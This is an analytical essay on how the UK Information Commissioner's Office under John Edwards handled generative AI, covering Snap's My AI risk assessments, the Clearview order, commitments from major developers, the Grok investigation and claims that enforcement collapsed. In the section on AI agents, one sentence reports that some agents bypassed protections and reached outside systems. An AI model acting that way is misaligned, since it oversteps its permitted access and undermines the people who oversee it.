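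In his reply the next month, Edwards promised a single set of rules on AI, cheaper compliance for small firms and easier transfers of data abroad. He repeated that growth depended on public trust. But he also boasted that companies "from Meta to Microsoft" were launching products in the UK before the EU because UK regulation was more predictable and pragmatic. The UK and EU laws were still very similar, so much of that advantage must have come from how the ICO applied them. This argument differs from the one about trust because it appeals to companies that find the EU too strict.

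On 17 March 2025 Edwards met the Chancellor, Rachel Reeves, to agree the plans, which appear in the ICO's *Package of measures unveiled to drive economic growth* (2025). The proposal on online advertising is a good example of how a change can benefit both privacy and business. All profitable digital advertising needed users' consent, however little it intruded on them, so advertisers had no reason to give up tracking, which earns the most. If the law dropped the consent requirement for low-risk advertising, companies would have an incentive to choose it.

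The plan for an "experimentation regime" fits his argument less well. The ICO would give businesses "comfort from enforcement" of certain rules while they tested new products under supervision, starting with the consent rules for advertising. Japan and South Korea already had similar schemes. A company needs this kind of exemption only if the law would otherwise stop its experiment, so by proposing the regime, the ICO accepted that data protection law sometimes blocks innovation.

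Progress was slow. The ICO (2026) told ministers on 30 January 2026 that it had funding to study and design the regime, but that data protection rules did not permit the real-world testing it had in mind. The law firm Slaughter and May noted that a consultation on automated decisions had also missed its end-of-2025 target. By then, the ICO had published its guidance on international transfers.

### Does a duty to support growth weaken protection?

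The 2025 Act, which Silkie Carlo blamed for weakening people's protections, also gave the ICO duties to consider innovation and competition. A regulator that has promised ministers growth may hesitate to order a popular product off the market. The ICO replies that protecting people remains its core job and that supporting innovation is a secondary duty. Edwards similarly said after meeting Reeves that data could bring growth "as long as the public can trust it will be appropriately protected".

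Ministers increased the pressure on regulators in January 2026. In *How will regulators enable safe AI-powered innovation*, Kendall and Kyle (2026) asked each regulator for a plan by May and an annual report on how it had helped AI to produce innovation and growth. They sent the letter to 19 regulators, according to its government page, Kendall and Kyle's *How will regulators support safe AI-powered innovation*. They adopted Edwards' premise that people will use AI only if they are confident it is safe. But they did not ask regulators to report how much harm they had prevented, so a regulator that followed the letter closely would measure growth more carefully than protection.

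The ICO (2026) announced its AI plan on 29 May, three months after Edwards had stepped back. Writing for the law firm Burges Salmon, Ward notes in *Artificial Intelligence* that the ICO's chief executive, Paul Arnold, signed the plan. Ward identifies two aims: people should understand and control how AI uses their data, and organisations should know what the law requires of them. In *ICO updates AI plans for 2026/27*, Linkomies lists commitments including the statutory AI code, guidance on AI agents, a guide to help the public make decisions about AI tools, and simpler versions of the sandbox and innovation services. Biometric Update's *UK ICO plans guidance to build public confidence in AI, biometrics deployments* reports that the ICO still saw its role as inspiring confidence in responsible AI, so Edwards' argument outlasted his time in charge.

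The exemptions remain the hardest part to reconcile with protection. Simmons & Simmons' *AI View* (2026) reported that in May 2026 the government announced a Regulating for Growth Bill with powers to create AI sandboxes across different sectors. According to MLex's *Sandbox to test AI uses is only feasible with new legislation* (2026), the ICO concluded in July that a sandbox with temporary exemptions from data protection law was feasible, but only if Parliament first passed an act with safeguards for people's rights and the ICO's independence.

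## What happened to developers who did not assess the risks?

Edwards told techUK in December 2023 that breaking data protection law "will not be profitable". He said the ICO would, where appropriate, set fines to match what a company had gained, and could order the company to delete everything it had gathered. By October 2026, none of the generative AI cases described below had ended in such a fine or a deletion order. Snap rewrote its risk assessment, and several larger companies changed their products or promised to. Edwards had cited the fine against the facial recognition company Clearview as an example, but it was still in the courts when he gave his last keynote.

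Edwards aimed the threat at "bad actors" who persistently misuse customers' information or use AI to gain an unfair advantage, not at every company with a weak DPIA. A fine that only matches the gain is a poor deterrent unless companies expect the ICO to catch them. If developers each make £10 million by skipping their checks and the ICO catches one in four, the average penalty is £2.5 million, so skipping the checks is still profitable.

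### Snap's chatbot

Snap, the American company behind Snapchat, began considering a generative AI feature in January 2023 and launched a chatbot called My AI for paying subscribers on 27 February. All UK users had it from 19 April. Between 1 March and 18 April, about 35.5% of the chatbot's average daily users were aged 13 to 17, according to the ICO's decision on the case.

When a user typed a question, Snap sent it to OpenAI, whose model wrote the reply. Snap also sent the user's earlier messages, their city if they had shared their location, and whether their stated age was 13 to 17. If the question suggested that the user wanted to buy something, Snap passed it to Microsoft, which supplied an advert to go in the reply. Some users told the chatbot their ethnicity or sexual orientation, which are special category data under the law.

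Snap had put My AI on the draft agenda for a meeting with the ICO, but the meeting took place on 20 April, the day after the full launch. The ICO then asked to see the DPIA. Snap declined because the DPIA was a "live document", and offered to answer the eight questions from Stephen Almond's blog post instead. On 19 May the ICO used its legal power to demand every version. It received four, the first dated three days before the launch. The third was dated the day of the ICO's demand, and the fourth was dated the day Snap first responded to it.

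The ICO opened an investigation in June and issued its preliminary enforcement notice on 6 October 2023. It provisionally found that the four DPIAs fell short on all four things the law requires them to contain. Snap sent a fifth version on 22 November.

| Required content | Provisional faults in the first four DPIAs | What Snap put in the fifth |
|---|---|---|
| Description of the processing | No adequate account of how Snap used data for adverts, or how long it kept each type | A step-by-step account of what Snap, OpenAI and Microsoft did with the data, and how long they kept it |
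| Necessity and proportionality | No consideration of how people's use of a chatbot might differ from their use of a search box | A comparison with older online services, including whether users would reveal more |
| Risks to people | Nothing on adverts aimed at teenagers, large-scale use of special category data, or users' grasp of the technology | Reasons for each risk rating, and a separate assessment for ages 13 to 17 |
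| Measures to reduce the risks | No extra protection for teenagers in the first two versions, though Snap thought the risks to them were "compounded" | Age-appropriate replies, information for parents and limits on help with homework |

Snap had also weakened a safeguard it relied on. In the first three DPIAs, it relied on an in-app notice that told users not to share confidential or sensitive information. It then moved that instruction to a support page without explaining why in the DPIA.

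The notice also covered the duty to consult the regulator about high risks. In all four versions, Snap recorded a "high" remaining risk to teenagers and marked it as "accepted", but it did not consult the ICO before launching. The ICO proposed to make Snap stop using UK users' data for My AI until the ICO confirmed that Snap had produced a compliant DPIA. Because the notice was provisional, Snap did not have to stop while it argued its case.

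Edwards told MPs later that month that he had publicised the notice to send the market a message. At techUK he called the investigation a signal to the rest of the industry, but stressed that the ICO had not reached any firm conclusions. Such publicity works quickly; Snap delivered the fifth DPIA less than seven weeks after the notice. It also damages a company's reputation before the regulator has heard its defence, and part of Snap's defence succeeded.

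Snap argued that the "high" rating was a mistake. A senior executive said in a signed witness statement that the company had rated the remaining risk as medium in meetings before the launch, but that someone had recorded it wrongly and staff had copied the error into later versions without noticing. The ICO accepted this explanation, but pointed out that Snap had made the same important error four times in a process it had described as "careful, thorough and rigorous".

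The ICO closed the case on 21 May 2024 without an enforcement notice. Almond, not Edwards, signed the decision. Commentators have disagreed about what it meant for the earlier DPIAs, and the answer depends on the legal duty. The ICO found that Snap had not broken the duty to consult, because Snap had not really believed that the risk was high. On the duty to carry out a proper DPIA, the ICO found only that Snap complied "as of 22 November 2023". It called the earlier risk assessments "cursory" and criticised their unexplained, single-word ratings, but it did not make its provisional finding against them final. By 22 November 2023, Snap had offered the chatbot for almost nine months without a DPIA that the ICO had found compliant, and it faced no penalty for that.

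A compliant DPIA does not mean that the product is safe or lawful. Snap predicted, for example, that people would be more cautious with My AI than with older services. The ICO accepted that Snap had considered the question, but did not decide whether the prediction was right or whether Snap's wider use of data for My AI was legal. The case also led to changes in the app. Snap revised the in-app notice in December 2023 and later let parents turn the chatbot off on their teenagers' accounts.

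Edwards misdescribed the case in his February 2026 keynote, when he said the ICO had intervened after Snap offered its chatbot to children under 13. In its decision, the ICO was concerned about users aged 13 to 17.

### The order to Clearview

Edwards gave Clearview as his example of a company ordered to delete data. In 2022 he fined the company £7.5 million for scraping billions of images from websites and social media without people's knowledge or consent. He also ordered it to stop collecting UK residents' data and to delete what it already held.

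Clearview had already successfully challenged this order at a tribunal by the time Edwards cited it at techUK. He acknowledged the defeat, but later in the same speech he warned companies that the ICO could make them delete their data "like we did with Clearview AI". The tribunal defeat made the order poor evidence for that warning.

The Upper Tribunal largely reversed that result in October 2025. In February 2026 the ICO was still waiting for a Court of Appeal hearing, and Edwards thought a ruling was unlikely before he left office. He said the case had sent a clear message that the ICO would act wherever a company was based. A foreign developer could equally have concluded that a company with good lawyers can dispute a fine for years.

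### Meta, LinkedIn and Microsoft

The ICO also obtained changes by talking to companies. According to its January 2026 page *We're influencing change to AI products and services*, its work led Microsoft, LinkedIn and Meta to change their generative AI products. Some changes improved transparency and security, while others paused the use of data until the company could meet its legal obligations. The ICO did not specify which company made which change.

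LinkedIn was one company that stopped training its models in the UK. RPC's *ICO Statement on Generative AI Model Training*, a law firm's briefing, predicted that LinkedIn would restart, perhaps in a different form, after further talks with the ICO. The ICO wanted companies that train AI on their users' data to make it simpler to object, offer clear opt-outs and explain the training in plain language.

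While it lasts, a voluntary pause protects people as well as an order does, and it starts sooner because the company has no order to appeal against. But the company can end the pause without breaking an order. Other developers also learn less from a private conversation than from a published decision with reasons.

The ICO wrote that an estimated 18 million people in the UK use AI and will benefit from the changes. That probably overstates the number who will benefit, because the figure covers all AI users and the changes were at three companies.

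### Supervising the largest developers

In March 2025 Edwards named foundation models as one of his targets, and that year the ICO set up a programme to supervise the companies that build them. It selected 11 developers based on their risk of breaking the rules, UK market share and use of higher-risk training data, as Stan reported in *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents* (2026).

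The ICO announced the results on 8 October 2026, almost four months after Edwards resigned. Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cohere, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Stability AI had made or committed to changes. DIGIT's *ICO Secures Better Data Protection from AI Developers* (2026) lists clearer information for the public, stronger ways for people to exercise their rights, and tougher assessments of safeguards. The ICO is monitoring whether the companies keep their commitments.

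Anthropic, for example, has updated its privacy policy for people who do not use its products to explain the separate purposes for which it uses personal data when developing a model. Apple has promised to add details of its training purposes, safety measures and filters to its privacy documents and its legitimate interests assessment, according to Privacy Laws & Business' *ICO makes ten leading AI companies change course*. Both measures concern how a company explains or justifies its training. Better explanations help people to object, but they don't reduce the amount of personal data that goes into a model.

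*Major AI Firms Pledge Data Protection Changes Following ICO Push* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the ICO requires developers to identify a lawful basis, be open about their training, let people exercise their rights, and show that their safeguards materially reduce risk. Lawful basis had been the first of Almond's eight questions, and three and a half years later the ICO was still telling the largest developers to identify one.

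### Can developers comply at all?

The ICO's most important finding was that current training practices across the industry "present technical challenges when it comes to complying with UK data protection law" (quoted in Privacy Laws & Business). These practices are also hard to reconcile with data protection by design. The ICO is raising the problem with the government because it thinks regulators, companies and ministers will have to solve it together.

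Snap could satisfy the ICO by assessing the risks more thoroughly and adding some safeguards, but a problem in the standard method of training is harder for a developer to fix. One reason, according to Poireault, is that reports increasingly show that people can extract training data from finished models. This may include email signatures, passwords and API keys, the codes that let one program use another.

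Special category data is another difficulty, because a developer that scrapes the web will probably collect some even if it tries to filter it out. Jameson, in *Mind the gap*, explains that none of the extra conditions for using such data fits model development neatly. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's regulators, has proposed a partial way out in draft guidelines. Collection that is incidental and residual might escape the strict ban if four conditions are met:

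- the processing resembles what a search engine does;
- the developer did not intend to collect the data;
- it was genuinely difficult to know beforehand whether scraping would capture it;
- the developer takes measures to stop the data from spreading.

The first condition seems hardest for a chatbot to meet, since it generates new text rather than pointing to existing pages as a search engine does. The ICO set out its position on special category data in October, and according to Jameson's article, the UK and EU approaches to such data differ.

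These problems make it harder for the ICO to punish developers. A regulator can fairly fine a company that ignored a safeguard its competitors use, but it is much harder to single out one company for a method the whole industry shares. An order to stop training would also affect products that millions of people already use. But if the ICO waits for the technology or the law to change, developers can go on profiting from practices that may be unlawful, which Edwards had said would not happen.

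### Grok and AI agents

The eleventh company in the programme was Elon Musk's xAI. The ICO paused its supervision of xAI after opening a formal investigation into its Grok chatbot. The investigation covers two companies, X.AI and X Internet Unlimited Company, which is part of the social network X. According to Poireault, the ICO is examining how they use personal data in connection with Grok, and the system's potential to generate harmful sexualised images and videos.

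Edwards called the Grok investigation "live" in February 2026, and Stan reported that it was still under way on 8 October. Grok may become a stronger test of Edwards' threat than Snap was, because a formal investigation can lead to a fine or an order and the alleged harm is more serious than a badly written DPIA.

The ICO has so far only made enquiries about AI agents. It has asked OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK government's AI Security Institute about recent tests and uses of agents, but has not accused any of them of breaking the law. Some agents had reportedly bypassed protections and reached outside systems, according to DIGIT. The ICO also asked developers and other experts to explain by 20 November how they manage the risks. Richard Nevinson, its director of technology regulation, said that an agent's autonomy "is not an excuse for poor compliance", much as Almond had said of generative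 AI in 2023.

### Was there a collapse in enforcement?

By late 2025 Edwards faced criticism for enforcing the law too little. In October MPs questioned him about the ICO's decision not to open a formal investigation into a Ministry of Defence leak of Afghans' personal details. In November civil society groups complained to Parliament of a "collapse in enforcement". The leak did not involve AI, but the ICO's record on AI is open to similar criticism.

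| Result | Cases involving AI |
|---|---|
| Fine | Clearview, £7.5 million, still in dispute in February 2026 |
| Binding order | Clearview, in the same dispute; Serco's leisure business |
| Change without an order | Snap; Microsoft, LinkedIn and Meta; Anthropic's privacy policy |
| Promise | Apple's privacy documents, and other commitments made in October 2026 |
| No result yet | Grok; the enquiries about agents |

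The fine and both orders concerned biometrics, not generative AI. The developers of chatbots appear only in the lower three rows.

Edwards answered his critics in his February 2026 keynote, though he did not mention the letter. He said the ICO had finite resources and faced almost endless demand. Complaints from the public had risen from over 40,000 in 2024/25 to 66,000 so far in 2025/26, and he expected perhaps 75,000 by year's end. Some people wanted the ICO to investigate every reported breach, while others wanted more guidance for business. Someone at a recent select committee hearing suggested auditing all the government's cloud storage contracts. He called these "all valid arguments" but said the ICO could not do everything at once, and that he was accountable for the choice.

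He also argued that litigation is a slow way to settle questions. The Clearview case had taken years of work, and such cases often fail to give the public and industry answers when they need them. He said the ICO should still go to court but had to choose its tools carefully.

The point about speed is persuasive for generative AI. Companies release new models every few months, and a ruling in 2030 about a chatbot from 2023 would help few of its users. But court cases can set precedents, which talks with companies cannot. The Upper Tribunal's judgment on Clearview clarified when UK law applies to foreign companies, and the ICO can use it against other foreign companies.

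Limited resources are a weaker excuse, because the ICO had the means to pursue large technology companies over children's data. It fined TikTok more than £12 million in 2023 and announced a £14 million fine for Reddit the day before Edwards spoke. He credited the ICO's work in this field with improving online privacy for up to 11 million children, and called enforcement "crucial" to it. By his own account, then, his greatest success came from combining advice with fines, whereas the ICO had so far relied mostly on advice with the developers of generative AI.
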